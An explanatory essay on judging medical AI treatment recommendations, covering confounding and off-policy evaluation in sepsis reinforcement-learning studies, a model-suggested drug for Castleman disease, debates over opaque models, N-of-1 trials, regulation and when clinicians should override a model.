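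An algorithm can allow for differences in severity only if they appear in the record. Suppose 1,000 patients fall into the same state. Doctors can see that 400 of them have cold, mottled skin, a sign of poor circulation that nobody records, and they give most of these patients a vasopressor.

| Patients | Died with the drug | Died without the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mottled skin (400) | 120 of 300 (40%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
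| Normal skin (600) | 3 of 60 (5%) | 54 of 540 (10%) |
| All, as the algorithm sees them (1,000) | 123 of 360 (34%) | 104 of 640 (16%) |

The drug lowers the risk of death by 10 percentage points in one group and 5 in the other. The algorithm has only the last row to learn from, where the drug seems to raise the risk by 18 points, so it learns never to recommend the drug.

Testing the rule on the same records would not reveal the mistake. In these records, 22.7% of all patients died, but only 16% of those who went without the drug did, so the rule would appear to save more than six lives per hundred patients. If doctors actually withheld the drug from everyone, half of the patients with mottled skin and a tenth of the others would die. Overall, 26% would die, about three more deaths per hundred patients than in the records.

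Gutman and colleagues note that hidden confounding can bias an estimate even with unlimited records of the same kind, and that no test on the data can rule it out. Developers can only measure more of what doctors know, or calculate how much a given amount of hidden confounding would change the result. Gutman and colleagues also recommend building a system around a single decision at a well-defined moment, with few options. Developers can then ask doctors what they knew at that moment and check whether it is in the record. The AI Clinician is far from this design because it chooses among 25 options every four hours.

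Hidden reasons can also bias the results in other directions. Habli and colleagues give the example of fluid loss that electronic records can't capture. The AI Clinician could recommend more fluid when a clinician can see that the patient already has too much.

Attempts to remove confounding can introduce new errors. Doctors often stop vasopressors when they can no longer save a patient, which makes stopping appear to cause death. Drudi and colleagues therefore excluded patients who had come off vasopressors at least a day before their records ended and then died within 24 hours. But they kept patients who came off the drugs and survived, so their data may make stopping look safer than it was.

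### Why so few records can test a rule

Off-policy evaluation can start, like a test on trial data, with the patients who happened to receive exactly what the rule recommends. There may be plenty of them for a single decision, but their number falls quickly over a series of decisions.

If clinicians match a fixed rule half the time at each of ten steps, only 1 record in 1,024 (2¹⁰) follows the rule throughout, or about 17 of 17,083 records. Drudi and colleagues' data cover three days in four-hour blocks, which could involve up to 18 steps.

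| Chance of a match at each step | Records left after 5 steps | After 10 steps | After 18 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 534 | 17 | 0 |
| 80% | 5,598 | 1,834 | 308 |
| 90% | 10,087 | 5,956 | 2,564 |

Past treatment records provide less evidence about a rule's results the more its advice differs from what clinicians did. A rule that agrees with clinicians 90% of the time is therefore much easier to test, but it also changes fewer treatment decisions. Weisenthal describes a way for developers to make this trade-off deliberately, by penalising a rule for departing from what clinicians do.

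The 17 matching patients are also not a fair sample, because doctors are more likely to match the rule for some patients than for others. Importance weighting corrects for this by giving each record the weight

w = product over all steps of (probability that the rule gives this treatment) / (probability that doctors give it)

A fixed rule gives its recommended treatment with probability 1 and any other with probability 0, so a record that departs from the rule at any step has a weight of 0. If doctors had a 50% chance of choosing the recommended treatment at each of ten steps, a matching record has a weight of 1,024 and stands in for the records that departed from the rule. Weighted importance sampling estimates the outcome as the weighted average, Σwᵢyᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of patient i's record and yᵢ is the patient's outcome. Dividing by the total of the weights makes the estimates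 slightly biased in small samples, but they vary less than if the sum were divided by the number of records.

In a trial with two equal arms, researchers know that each patient had a 50% chance of getting either treatment. With hospital records they have to estimate these probabilities, and small errors multiply. If the true probability is 50% but the model estimates 45% at each of ten steps, the weight is almost three times too large.

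The weights can also let one patient dominate the result. Suppose that 16 of the 17 matching records have a weight of 1,024. In the remaining record, the doctors twice made a choice that they make only 5% of the time in that state, so its weight is 100 times as large. This patient then has 86% of the total weight. If the patient survived, the estimated death rate under the rule would be only 14% even if the other 16 all died. Statisticians measure this problem with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here is about 1.3 patients.

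Drudi and colleagues' results show how misleading the estimates can be. They trained each model 250 times and reported its best score, with higher scores meaning fewer deaths. They also scored some deliberately crude rules.

| Rule | Best average score | Best lower 95% confidence limit |
|---|---|---|
| What clinicians did | 53.3 | 53.3 |
| Random treatment | 82.6 | 82.6 |
| Rebuilt AI Clinician, 48 variables | 90.4 | 86.0 |
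| Never give fluids or vasopressors | 92.9 | 91.3 |
| Model using 6 heart and breathing variables | 97.3 | 96.2 |

By Drudi and colleagues' conversion, a score of 90 corresponds to a death rate of about 8.6%. It is implausible that septic patients do best without fluids or vasopressors, or that random treatment beats intensive care doctors. Picking the best of 250 uncertain scores favours lucky runs, and for most of the AI models the typical lower limit was below zero. Confounding may also contribute, because doctors probably withheld both treatments mainly from patients who looked likely to recover without them.

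Drudi and colleagues conclude that the six-variable model contains valuable information, but acknowledge that such scores can't establish that a rule would outperform clinicians. A method that scores giving no treatment higher than following the AI Clinician gives little reason to believe either score. Doctors who read that a learned rule would save many lives should ask how an obviously bad rule scores on the same test.

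### When to start vasopressin

Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) studied a much narrower decision in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, the OVISS study. Doctors usually give patients with septic shock norepinephrine first and may later add a second vasopressor, vasopressin. Each hour, for up to 120 hours, the OVISS rule recommends either starting vasopressin or continuing without it.

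The researchers trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals. They then compared its advice with what doctors had done for 10,217 patients in 227 other American hospitals.

| At the start of vasopressin | Doctors | OVISS rule |
|---|---|---|
| Patients given vasopressin | 31% | 87% |
| Median time since shock began | 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Median norepinephrine dose (µg/kg/min) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
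| Median lactate, which rises in shock (mmol/L) | 3.6 | 2.5 |

After adjustment for recorded differences, the odds of dying in hospital were lower when doctors' decisions matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% interval 0.73 to 0.91). The ratio compares the odds at each hour, so it does not mean the rule would prevent 19% of deaths. The rule also scored 31 reward points higher (15 to 52) under weighted importance sampling.

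Few patients had received the recommended care. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule recommended it, only 338 (14%) started it in the hour the rule advised. Most of the other patients for whom the rule recommended vasopressin never received it. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care specialist Natalie Achamallah says the study doesn't show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

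The rule's advice is close to current guidelines, which suggest adding vasopressin once norepinephrine reaches about 0.25 to 0.5 µg/kg/min. Its estimated benefit is harder to reconcile with the trials. Hiroto and colleagues report that VASST, a trial comparing vasopressin with norepinephrine, found no overall reduction in deaths, though patients with less severe shock may have benefited. The VANISH trial started vasopressin at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.16 µg/kg/min, below the rule's 0.20, and found no significant difference in mortality. A meta-analysis of trials of vasopressin and similar drugs put the relative risk of death at 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04.

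That range is compatible with a modest benefit, and none of these trials tested a rule that picks the starting hour for each patient. VANISH still gives reason to doubt that starting early is enough to produce a large benefit. Hiroto and colleagues consider starting at around 0.2 promising but still investigational. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients*, a commentary from the Society of Critical Care Medicine, cites another 2025 study of records and concludes that the severity of shock matters more than arbitrary time limits.

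### What the OVISS result depends on

Kalimouttou and colleagues reported that their model did better than three simple rules, which start vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4 mmol/L, when norepinephrine exceeds 0.7 µg/kg/min, or when blood pressure is still low 12 hours after shock began. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, object that these rules are not clinically relevant, because guidelines and existing evidence already favour starting earlier. They suggest thresholds of 2 mmol/L, 0.25 µg/kg/min and 6 hours instead. The lack of a comparison with these earlier thresholds is a serious gap in the evidence. If starting vasopressin at 0.25 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine did as well as the model, doctors could follow a rule they can remember and check, and the study would support earlier vasopressin but not individual recommendations.

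The reward is also open to question. The algorithm lost 20 points for a death but gained 1 point for every hour a patient survived, plus points for improvements such as lower lactate. The Bottom Line points out that, if only survival and death are counted, a patient who leaves intensive care after 24 hours scores the same as one who dies after 44 hours (44 minus 20). Murray and colleagues warn that small rewards can add up until they outweigh the penalty for death. When Kalimouttou and colleagues weighted the rewards differently, or used two-hour instead of one-hour blocks, the reduction in deaths was no longer statistically significant.

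They measured the threat from hidden confounding with an E-value, which is how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be associated with both following the rule and survival to explain the whole result. For a risk ratio R above 1, it is

E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

Using a standard approximation for common outcomes, an odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to an R of about 1.11, which gives the published E-value of 1.46. The same formula gives an E-value of about 1.27 for an odds ratio of 0.91, the weaker end of the interval. A factor of that strength would be enough to make the result compatible with no benefit.

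The records left out which antibiotics patients received and whether doctors had controlled the source of infection. These omissions could bias the result, because a team that gives antibiotics promptly may also start vasopressin promptly. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that following the rule might improve outcomes partly through closer monitoring, but if the monitoring saved the patients, giving them vasopressin earlier would not reproduce the benefit. They found no problem in two checks for bias, but when they added hospital and unit characteristics in one dataset, the odds ratio was 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01, which includes no effect.

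### Moving a rule to another hospital

OVISS tested its rule elsewhere more thoroughly than most such studies. Nguyen and colleagues describe a review of 95 studies of AI for mechanical ventilation, most of which used past records from a single centre. They warn that sepsis models can perform worse in hospitals unlike those that supplied the training data, and can get worse over time as patients, treatments and record-keeping change.

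The same rule can also change practice differently at different hospitals. At the Boston hospital in OVISS, doctors started vasopressin a median of 4 hours after shock began, compared with 5 under the rule. In the dataset from 208 hospitals across the United States, the median was 6 hours for doctors and 3 under the rule. A Boston doctor who heard only that the rule recommends earlier treatment would wrongly expect it to start vasopressin sooner than doctors there already did.

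Differences in the records make such comparisons even harder. In Boston, 1% of patients were recorded as being on a ventilator when shock began, compared with 57% in a Pennsylvania hospital system. Part of that gap may be due to how the data were collected, since two of the OVISS datasets covered only intensive care. Murray and colleagues add that researchers can't reliably identify septic shock in the Boston and national datasets using the study's definition.

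Agreement between hospitals makes chance and local quirks less likely explanations for a finding, but it does less to rule out confounding. If doctors everywhere give more vasopressors to patients with mottled skin, and no hospital records the mottling, the drugs will look harmful in every hospital's data.

### What a chatbot's suggestion is evidence of

The AI Clinician and OVISS at least learned from what happened to patients, whereas a chatbot built on a language model first learns to imitate text. Weisenthal points out that the chatbot's answer about statins will depend on its training text. It will stress side effects if that text came mainly from online discussions of them, the drug's mechanism if it came from physiology textbooks, and official thresholds if it came from guidelines.

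Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce answers that users prefer, which still isn't the same as learning which treatment works. Weisenthal cites evidence that medical recommendations can change depending on whether a clinician or an insurance agent asks, although the drug's effect on the patient is the same. Training a chatbot to pass medical exams has the same problem, because the answer key records experts' beliefs rather than the outcomes of patients given each treatment.

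A model trained on doctors' notes would learn to imitate their treatment decisions. If doctors in some community prescribed statins only by cholesterol level, the model would learn to recommend them the same way, whether or not this reduced heart attacks. Its recommendations indicate what those doctors would probably do, which can be useful to an inexperienced doctor, but they give no independent reason to think those doctors are right.

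Imitating doctors can still be safer than following a rule learned from outcomes. In the mottled-skin example, doctors gave the drug to 36% of patients. If a model copied only this proportion and chose patients at random, the death rate would be 23.5%. Under the rule designed to minimise deaths, it would be 26%, because confounding led the rule to withhold an effective drug.

A chatbot may also search the literature and base its answer on a trial. The doctor should then judge the trial and whether it applies to the patient. The chatbot's answer adds nothing to the trial's evidence, and matching answers from several chatbots that learned from similar text are not independent confirmation.

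### Weighing records against a trial

When a recommendation learned from records contradicts a trial, a clinician should ask its developers:

- What did doctors know when they chose the treatment that the record leaves out?
- How many patients like this one received the recommended treatment throughout, and what was the effective sample size?
- Did the rule do better than current guidelines, or only better than usual care and weak alternatives?
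- How strong would an unrecorded factor have to be to explain the benefit, and is there a plausible candidate?
- Does the benefit survive reasonable changes to the reward and the time blocks?
- Can the same method and records reproduce the trial's result in patients who would have qualified for the trial?

The last check is especially informative because few others can estimate the size of the confounding. In the invented case where a drug lowered deaths by 5 percentage points in a trial but seemed to raise them by 9 points in doctors' records, it would show an error of 14 points. If a method reproduces the trial's result, there is some reason to trust it for patients the trial left out, although doctors may have treated these patients for different reasons that weren't recorded.

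The weight the records deserve depends on how many of the trial's patients resemble the one being treated. Suppose a vast set of records leaves almost no chance error, but confounding could easily have moved the estimate by 3 points in either direction. A doctor could treat those 3 points as a standard error and weight each source by its precision. Against the invented trial of 10,000 patients, with a standard error of 0.8 points, the records get only about 7% of the weight. If only 156 of the trial's patients resemble the one being treated, and the doctor relies on those alone, the trial's standard error is 6.1 points and the records get about 80%. The two sources count equally when the trial has about 640 such patients.

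Treatment records can outweigh a trial that included few comparable patients or did not test the choice the doctor faces, if the likely confounding is small compared with the estimated effect. They should rarely outweigh a large trial that compared the same treatments in the same kind of patient.

For a patient with persistently low blood pressure on 0.3 µg/kg/min of norepinephrine, guidelines already support adding vasopressin, and the OVISS rule is a small further reason to do so. But a quarter of the vasopressin starts the rule recommended were at norepinephrine doses of 0.08 µg/kg/min or less. No trial has tested the rule's selection of those patients, so a doctor who follows it isn't contradicting a precise trial result. However, the evidence for treating them that early comes almost entirely from patient records, and a moderately strong unmeasured factor could explain the benefit seen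 in them.

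## Recommendations that no comparable study covers

The OVISS rule concerned a drug that doctors already used in thousands of patients with septic shock. A model can also recommend a drug that nobody with the patient's disease has ever taken, or a combination of drugs that no other patient has had. The doctor then has no comparable group, in a trial or in hospital records, against which to check the recommendation, and has to look for other reasons to accept or reject it.

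### The first patient to take adalimumab for Castleman disease

Idiopathic multicentric Castleman disease is a rare disorder in which the immune system releases too many inflammatory proteins, which can cause several organs to fail. Between 25% and 35% of patients die within five years. Siltuximab, the only drug approved for it in the United States, blocks one of these proteins, interleukin-6, and works in 40–50% of patients.

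Mumau, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Targeting TNF Signaling in Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease*, describe a man with the most severe form of the disease who had relapsed five times and was preparing for hospice care. His doctors gave him adalimumab, which blocks the inflammatory protein tumour necrosis factor (TNF). Doctors already used the drug for conditions such as arthritis and Crohn's disease, but this was its first use in Castleman disease, according to Penn Medicine's *AI tool helps find life-saving medicine for rare disease* (2025). His blood tests and organ function recovered within 60 days. By publication, he had been in remission for 22 months, his longest since diagnosis.

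The researchers had found signs of increased TNF activity in patients' blood. In parallel, they used a machine learning model to score about 4,000 existing drugs as treatments for every disease. For Castleman disease, adalimumab ranked just below the drugs that block interleukin-6. The model scored pairs of drugs and diseases, so it would have given the same ranking for anyone with this disease. This man's doctors considered how ill he was and which drugs had already failed him.

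His remission is evidence that adalimumab works, but the strength of that evidence depends on how likely he was to have a remission anyway. Suppose there was a 10% chance beforehand that the drug works, meaning that half of patients like him have a long remission when they take it. His remission raises that chance to 53% if only 5% of such patients would have a long remission without an effective drug, but to just 18% if 25% would. He was also still taking other drugs for the disease, and Mumau and colleagues do not list the anti-cancer drugs from his previous regimen in the new one, so adalimumab may not have been the only change.

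Doctors are also more likely to publish a dramatic recovery than a failure. If they gave useless drugs to 20 such patients, each with a 5% chance of remission anyway, there would be a 64% chance of at least one remission to report.

A trial would settle the question, but trials in rare diseases often fail to recruit. *A Placebo-Controlled Exploratory Trial of Sirolimus for Tocilizumab-Resistant Idiopathic Multicentric Castleman Disease* (Koga, Sumiyoshi and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of another repurposed drug, sirolimus, that was meant to enrol 20 patients at eight Japanese centres but enrolled two. The pandemic discouraged patients from taking part, and a change in the drug's formulation made it hard to obtain a matching placebo. Neither patient improved on the main measure, a disease activity score from 0 to 16, but the one taking sirolimus started at 1, which left almost no room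 to improve.

Doctors may therefore adopt a treatment long before anyone completes a trial of it. CDCN's *Treatment Discoveries and Repurposing Advances*, a list kept by a Castleman disease research network, dates the first use of sirolimus for the disease to 2014. Guidelines included it in 2018, a year before an American trial began. For adalimumab, the list gives only the first successful case and classes the drug as needing further investigation.

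### Chan's argument against unexplained recommendations

Some philosophers think doctors should rarely act on a recommendation they can't explain, even from a reliable model. Chan (2023), in *Black-box assisted medical decisions*, gives an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. Doctors must give patients care that is effective and respects their dignity and autonomy.
2. To give such care, a doctor must be able to explain the diagnosis and the recommended treatment.
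3. If a doctor lets an opaque model choose the treatment, nobody can explain the choice.
4. Doctors should therefore not rely on opaque models, unless they can confirm the recommendation independently or the patient's prospects are so poor that there is little to lose.

Chan takes the duties in the first premise from the American Medical Association's code of ethics, and few doctors would dispute them. The claim that good care requires explanation is more controversial. Chan argues that patients can't make an informed choice between treatments without knowing why the doctor favours one. Patients who understand the reason are also more likely to put up with side effects. And a doctor may need to know roughly how the treatment works to relieve those side effects without undermining it.

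These are good reasons to explain the treatment, but they don't all require an explanation of the model. The man's doctors could tell him that patients like him seem to produce too much TNF and that adalimumab blocks it. They could also tell him the drug's usual side effects and that nobody with his disease had tried it. He could then decide without knowing how a computer had ranked 4,000 drugs. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus. They object that many arguments for explainability confuse using a model with letting it make the decision.

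Whether the model in this case was opaque is also debatable. Mumau and colleagues cite *KGML-xDTD*, which describes a model that uses a knowledge graph, a network of recorded links between drugs, proteins, diseases and other biological entities. The model predicts whether a drug treats a disease and suggests a path of links that might explain how. For adalimumab, the suggested mechanism involved inhibiting CD4 T cells, the immune cells in which the laboratory work had found excess TNF.

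A plausible path may not be the reason for the model's prediction. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, point out that a tool for explaining an opaque model can be just as opaque, so a convincing display does not prove what the model did. A doctor can still check whether the biology in the path is sound, and this gives useful evidence about the drug even if the doctor learns nothing about the model from it.

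Chan recognises that opaque models are most attractive when they suggest treatments that trials have tested only in other diseases. If one of those diseases is similar enough to the patient's for the doctor to judge that the treatment will probably work, Chan counts that judgement as independent confirmation. Otherwise, Chan thinks the doctor would not be confident enough to recommend the treatment.

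A doctor can have good reason to offer a drug that probably won't work. A drug with a 10% chance of producing a remission doubles the patient's chances if every other option has a 5% chance, but it is a bad choice if the standard treatment has an 80% chance.

This is also the best case for Chan's exception for patients with very poor prospects. A mistake does less harm when the prognosis is poor, but the model is no more likely to be right. A dying patient can still lose comfort, time at home or several weeks of life to an infection caused by the drug. Chan therefore requires informed consent and suggests criteria like those for experimental therapies.

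### Is lithium a fair comparison?

The philosopher Alex John London objects that medicine already relies on treatments nobody can explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium for decades to stabilise mood, and London says researchers still can't explain its effect. In a passage that Blackman and Veerapen quote, he argues that the results of rigorous testing are often more reliable than the theories meant to explain them. If doctors may prescribe lithium on that basis, it seems inconsistent to forbid them to follow an accurate but opaque model.

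Chan replies that doctors prescribing lithium still know their main reasons, including that the patient has unstable moods, what kinds of people took part in the trials and how often the treatment succeeded. With an opaque model, they don't know which facts about the patient led to the recommendation. Blackman and Veerapen answer that a doctor can compare the patient with the people in a model's training data, just as with trial participants. Chan anticipates this point, arguing that knowing who was in the data doesn't show which of their characteristics influenced the model.

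More importantly, researchers have tested lithium in people with the illness it treats, so they know that it works even though they don't know how. The doctors who used adalimumab for Castleman disease had a plausible idea of how it might work but no evidence that it did. A drug untested in the patient's disease has much weaker support than lithium by London's own standard of rigorous testing. Lithium is a fairer comparison for the oxygen-target model described earlier, because researchers compared that model's predictions with the results of a randomised trial.

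A defender of the model could say that its developers have tested it, even if nobody has tested this particular drug. The recommendation would then be credible because it came from a reliable source.

### Reliable on which cases?

Durán and Jongsma defend a view of this kind, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor can be justified in believing a model's result if the model is reliable, even if no human can follow how the model reached it. They add that reliability is "necessary but not sufficient" for acting on the result, because the doctor still has to work out what is desirable for the patient.

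When no study covers a recommendation, it is hard to know whether the model's output is even a good reason to believe the treatment would work. A common way to test such models is to hide some known treatments and check whether the model identifies them. Suppose that 8 of 4,000 existing drugs would help patients with some disease, and that the model flags 90% of the drugs that work and 1% of those that don't. In a test with equal numbers of effective and ineffective drugs, 99% of the drugs it flagged would work. Among all 4,000, it would flag about 7 effective drugs and 40 ineffective ones, so only 15% of the flagged drugs would work. The top-ranked drug should be more likely to work than the average flagged drug, but the 99% result doesn't show how much more likely.

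The error rates could also be higher for a rare disease than in the test. Known treatments are mostly for diseases that researchers have studied for years, so the model has more information about those diseases. *Bridging data and discovery*, a survey of knowledge graphs in science, describes a model called TxGNN that makes predictions for more than 17,000 diseases, including some with no known treatment. Developers can imitate the lack of a known treatment by hiding every treatment for a disease and its close relatives before they train the model. But they can do this only with diseases that have a treatment. Perhaps no existing drug works for some of the others, and the model will still rank one drug first.

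Blackman and Veerapen quote a warning about a much smaller change of setting. A model for detecting eye disease had outperformed specialists during development, but many images from a hospital in Thailand were too poorly lit to use. They reply that transparent testing can reveal such weaknesses, and that an explainable model can also fail in a new setting. Both points are fair, but a hospital can test an eye model on its own patients before relying on it, whereas nobody can test a drug recommendation this way if no one with the disease has taken the drug.

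In the Castleman case, the model ranked drugs that block interleukin-6 above adalimumab, and those drugs do help many patients. This is reassuring only if the training data didn't already list them as treatments. A better test would be to compare the model's suggestions of untried treatments with the results of later trials.

### Evidence from biology, related diseases and other models

The laboratory findings gave the man's doctors a reason, independent of the model, to try adalimumab. When the researchers stimulated one type of immune cell from ten patients and ten healthy people, 43% of the patients' cells produced TNF, compared with 17% of the healthy people's. But many inflammatory illnesses might raise TNF, so the excess could be a result of Castleman disease rather than a cause. Even a well-established mechanism doesn't guarantee that a drug will work. Siltuximab blocks interleukin-6,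 the best-known driver of the disease, but helps no more than about half of patients.

Researchers often treat a plausible mechanism as a reason to test a drug. The review *Artificial intelligence in drug research and development* describes a method that selected 30 candidate drugs for sarcoidosis (an inflammatory disease) and Wilms' tumour (a childhood kidney cancer). Researchers proposed the leading candidates for clinical trials because their mechanisms fitted the diseases. These candidates included an antipsychotic for Wilms' tumour.

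Experience in related diseases is usually a better guide to a drug's harms than to its benefits. Doctors know from treating arthritis and Crohn's disease what dose of adalimumab to use and that it can increase the risk of infection. They know less about how safe it is with the other drugs the man was taking, some of which also affect the immune system. A combination unique to one patient may have worse side effects than each drug has alone.

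A second model that makes the same recommendation can provide further support. Derraz, Breda and colleagues (2024), in *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, suggest that regulators could require advice from at least two AI systems, based on different methods or training data. In the example with 4,000 drugs, suppose a second model has the same error rates as the first. How much its agreement adds depends on whether it makes the same mistakes:

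| Second model | Effective drugs both flag | Ineffective drugs both flag | Share of joint suggestions that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its mistakes independently | 6.5 | 0.4 | 94% |
| Repeats half of the first model's false alarms | 6.5 | 20 | 25% |
| Always gives the same answer as the first | 7.2 | 40 | 15% |

The doctor should find out whether a second model learned from the same databases and literature as the first before counting it as a second opinion. The laboratory results in the Castleman case were stronger corroboration than another model's agreement would have been, because they came from new measurements on patients.

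Doctors could also learn from the model's record on similar requests. Someone would have to register each patient before treatment and report every result, including failures. The patients would have different diseases and take different drugs, so the record would show how often the model's untested suggestions succeed, not whether a particular drug works. The record would take time to become informative. If none of the first ten patients improved, the true success rate could be as high as 26%. If three improved, it could be from about 7% to 65%.

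The laboratory findings, the experience with adalimumab in other diseases and the lack of good alternatives justified trying the drug in the man's case. The findings and experience alone would not have justified giving adalimumab instead of siltuximab, the approved drug, to a newly diagnosed patient, who would have had a 40–50% chance of responding to siltuximab.

### Testing the recommendation on the patient

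For some conditions, the doctor can test the recommendation on the patient in an N-of-1 trial. Suppose a woman has a rare nerve disease that causes constant pain. A model recommends a drug that nobody with her disease has taken, but other patients' experience shows that it starts to work within days and wears off just as fast. The trial could go like this:

1. The woman and her doctor choose her average daily pain score, from 0 to 10, as the outcome. They agree that she will keep taking the drug only if it lowers the score by at least 1 point on average.
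2. They plan five pairs of two-week periods. In each pair, she will take the drug for one period and a placebo for the other.
3. For each pair, a pharmacist tosses a coin to decide which comes first. The capsules look identical, and neither the woman nor her doctor knows which are which.
4. She records her pain every day. The doctor ignores the first week of each period, when the previous capsules might still have an effect.
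5. After 20 weeks, the pharmacist reveals the order, and the doctor subtracts her score on the drug from her score on the placebo in each pair.

| Pair | Pain on placebo | Pain on drug | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 6.3 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 5.7 | 4.6 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 6.2 | 4.4 | 1.8 |

The average reduction is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval from 0.8 to 2.4, so she keeps taking the drug. If the drug did nothing, the chance that it would look better than the placebo in all five pairs would be 1 in 32, compared with 1 in 2 for a single pair.

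The result is an average for this woman over 20 weeks, so it can't show whether the drug will still be safe and effective in five years. But if several people with her disease completed similar trials, doctors could combine the results and begin to build the missing group study.

The method works only if the condition is fairly stable and the treatment acts and wears off quickly. If the woman's disease were steadily worsening, later periods would look worse whatever she took. If the drug's effect lasted for months, it would carry over into the placebo periods and make the drug look less effective than it was. And if the drug cured her, there would be nothing left to measure in later periods.

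Adalimumab for severe Castleman disease does not meet these conditions because the drug takes weeks to leave the body and a relapse during a placebo period could kill the patient. The patient who received a placebo in Koga and colleagues' trial unintentionally went through roughly half of an N-of-1 trial. His disease score rose from 3 to 5 during 16 weeks on placebo and fell back to 3 after he switched to sirolimus. This is encouraging, but he knew when he was taking sirolimus, and a disease that flares up and subsides could produce the same pattern by itself.

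### Time-limited treatment

When an N-of-1 trial is impossible, the doctor can give the treatment for a fixed time and decide beforehand what would justify continuing. For a patient like the man with Castleman disease, the doctor and patient might write down the following before the first dose:

- **Benefit:** a blood marker of inflammation has fallen by at least half, and the platelet count has returned to normal, on two tests a week apart.
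- **Review date:** 60 days after the first dose.
- **Reasons to stop early:** a serious infection, or further decline in the function of any organ.
- **Other treatment:** all other drugs stay the same until the review, unless changing them becomes medically necessary.
- **If the drug fails:** the patient stops taking it and chooses between another treatment and hospice care.

Without such a rule, a hopeful doctor can easily mistake ordinary variation for success. Suppose a patient's results look good on 20% of visits even if the drug does nothing. If the doctor checks once a month and accepts any good result as evidence of benefit, the chance of an apparent success within six months is 74%, assuming the visits are independent. With a single review on a date chosen in advance, the chance is 20%.

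The review date should depend on how quickly the drug works in related diseases. A patient reviewed too early may stop taking an effective drug, while one reviewed too late spends longer on a useless drug and may become too ill to try anything else.

Even with a good rule, time-limited treatment can't show that the drug caused an improvement, because there is no comparison with a placebo. The rule does prevent the doctor from continuing a failing treatment indefinitely because of a model's prediction. If the patient recovers, it is harder to decide whether to stop the drug. Stopping would help to show whether the drug was responsible, but if a relapse could be fatal, most patients will reasonably prefer to keep taking it.

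### Regulating therapies for one patient

Regulators normally approve a medicine if its benefits outweigh its risks in a defined population. Derraz and colleagues argue that this balance is of limited value for highly personalised cancer therapies, such as immune cells engineered to attack the mutations in one patient's tumour. They propose using N-of-1 trials to measure benefit and risk in individual patients. But a patient can't alternate between engineered cells and a placebo, because the cells can remain in the body and the tumour may grow in the meantime. The trial would then amount to careful monitoring of one course of treatment, with the same weaknesses as other uncontrolled treatment. Derraz and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how much evidence doctors should have before the first dose, or how far one patient's result applies to others.

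They also suggest that AI systems could advise tumour boards, the panels of specialists who plan cancer treatment, as long as humans make the final decision. Several experts would then consider an unusual recommendation, though none of them would have seen the treatment used in that disease either. Another option is the "airlock" classification proposed in Britain, which would temporarily allow medium-risk devices onto the market, with the monitoring required for high-risk ones, until regulators understood the risks. This would be useful for software that recommends untested treatments only if hospitals reported the outcome for every patient who followed its advice.

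Derraz and colleagues wrote in 2024 that American rules exempt some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must give non-urgent advice, offer alternatives, and show the basis and evidence for its recommendations. An opaque model that recommends an untested treatment would have trouble meeting these conditions. A stricter draft paper from the European Medicines Agency classed all medicine-related uses of AI in precision oncology as high-risk and called for fall-back treatments in case the technology failed.

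Derraz and colleagues also warn that developers must not use claims of personalisation to avoid thorough evaluation of therapies that are largely the same for large groups of patients. Adalimumab, for example, is the same drug for everyone who takes it. David Fajgenbaum, the senior researcher on the Castleman study, told Penn Medicine that a few thousand people worldwide probably have a similarly deadly flare-up each year. That is enough for an international trial, or at least a registry of everyone who tries the drug, which would give later patients more evidence than the model's ranking and one man's recovery.

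## When a clinician's own judgement is a reason to override

The doctors who tried adalimumab for Castleman disease had laboratory results as well as a model's ranking. Often a doctor has only what they know about the patient. That knowledge is the best reason to override a recommendation when it includes a fact the model lacks and the fact changes which treatment is better.

### The professor with a broken leg

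The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). A formula gives a high probability that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the formula. Broken legs are rare, so the formula's designers had no reason to include them.

A model might recommend an antibiotic for a patient who tells her doctor that the same drug once nearly killed her, a reaction missing from her record. A false input has the same effect as a missing one. If the laboratory swapped two blood samples, the model may have recommended a dose based on another patient's kidney function.

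A fact the model lacked justifies an override only if it changes the expected effect of the treatment enough to change the choice. Suppose a model recommends a statin, and the doctor then learns that the patient's brother died young of a heart attack. The model may have underestimated the patient's risk, but a higher risk usually makes a statin more useful.

Meehl presented the broken leg as an exception. In nearly all of the roughly 20 studies he reviewed, simple formulas did at least as well as clinicians. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis by William Grove and colleagues, covered 136 studies from psychology and medicine. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and clinicians did substantially better in at most 16% of the studies. These studies compared predictions with outcomes that researchers could observe, so they are weaker evidence about effect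 models.

Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) that people who are free to override a formula tend to find too many exceptions. Suppose a model recommends the better treatment for 90 of 100 patients. A doctor overrides it 15 times, correcting 6 of its 10 mistakes but also changing 9 of its 90 correct recommendations. The number of patients who get the better treatment falls from 90 to 87.

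If there are two treatments and mistakes in either direction are equally serious, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right. If the model is right 90% of the time, the reason for overriding must be more than nine times as common among patients the model is wrong about as among those it is right about. In the example, it is only six times as common (60% against 10%). A documented severe allergy to the recommended drug would easily pass this test, but a slightly unusual blood result probably wouldn't.

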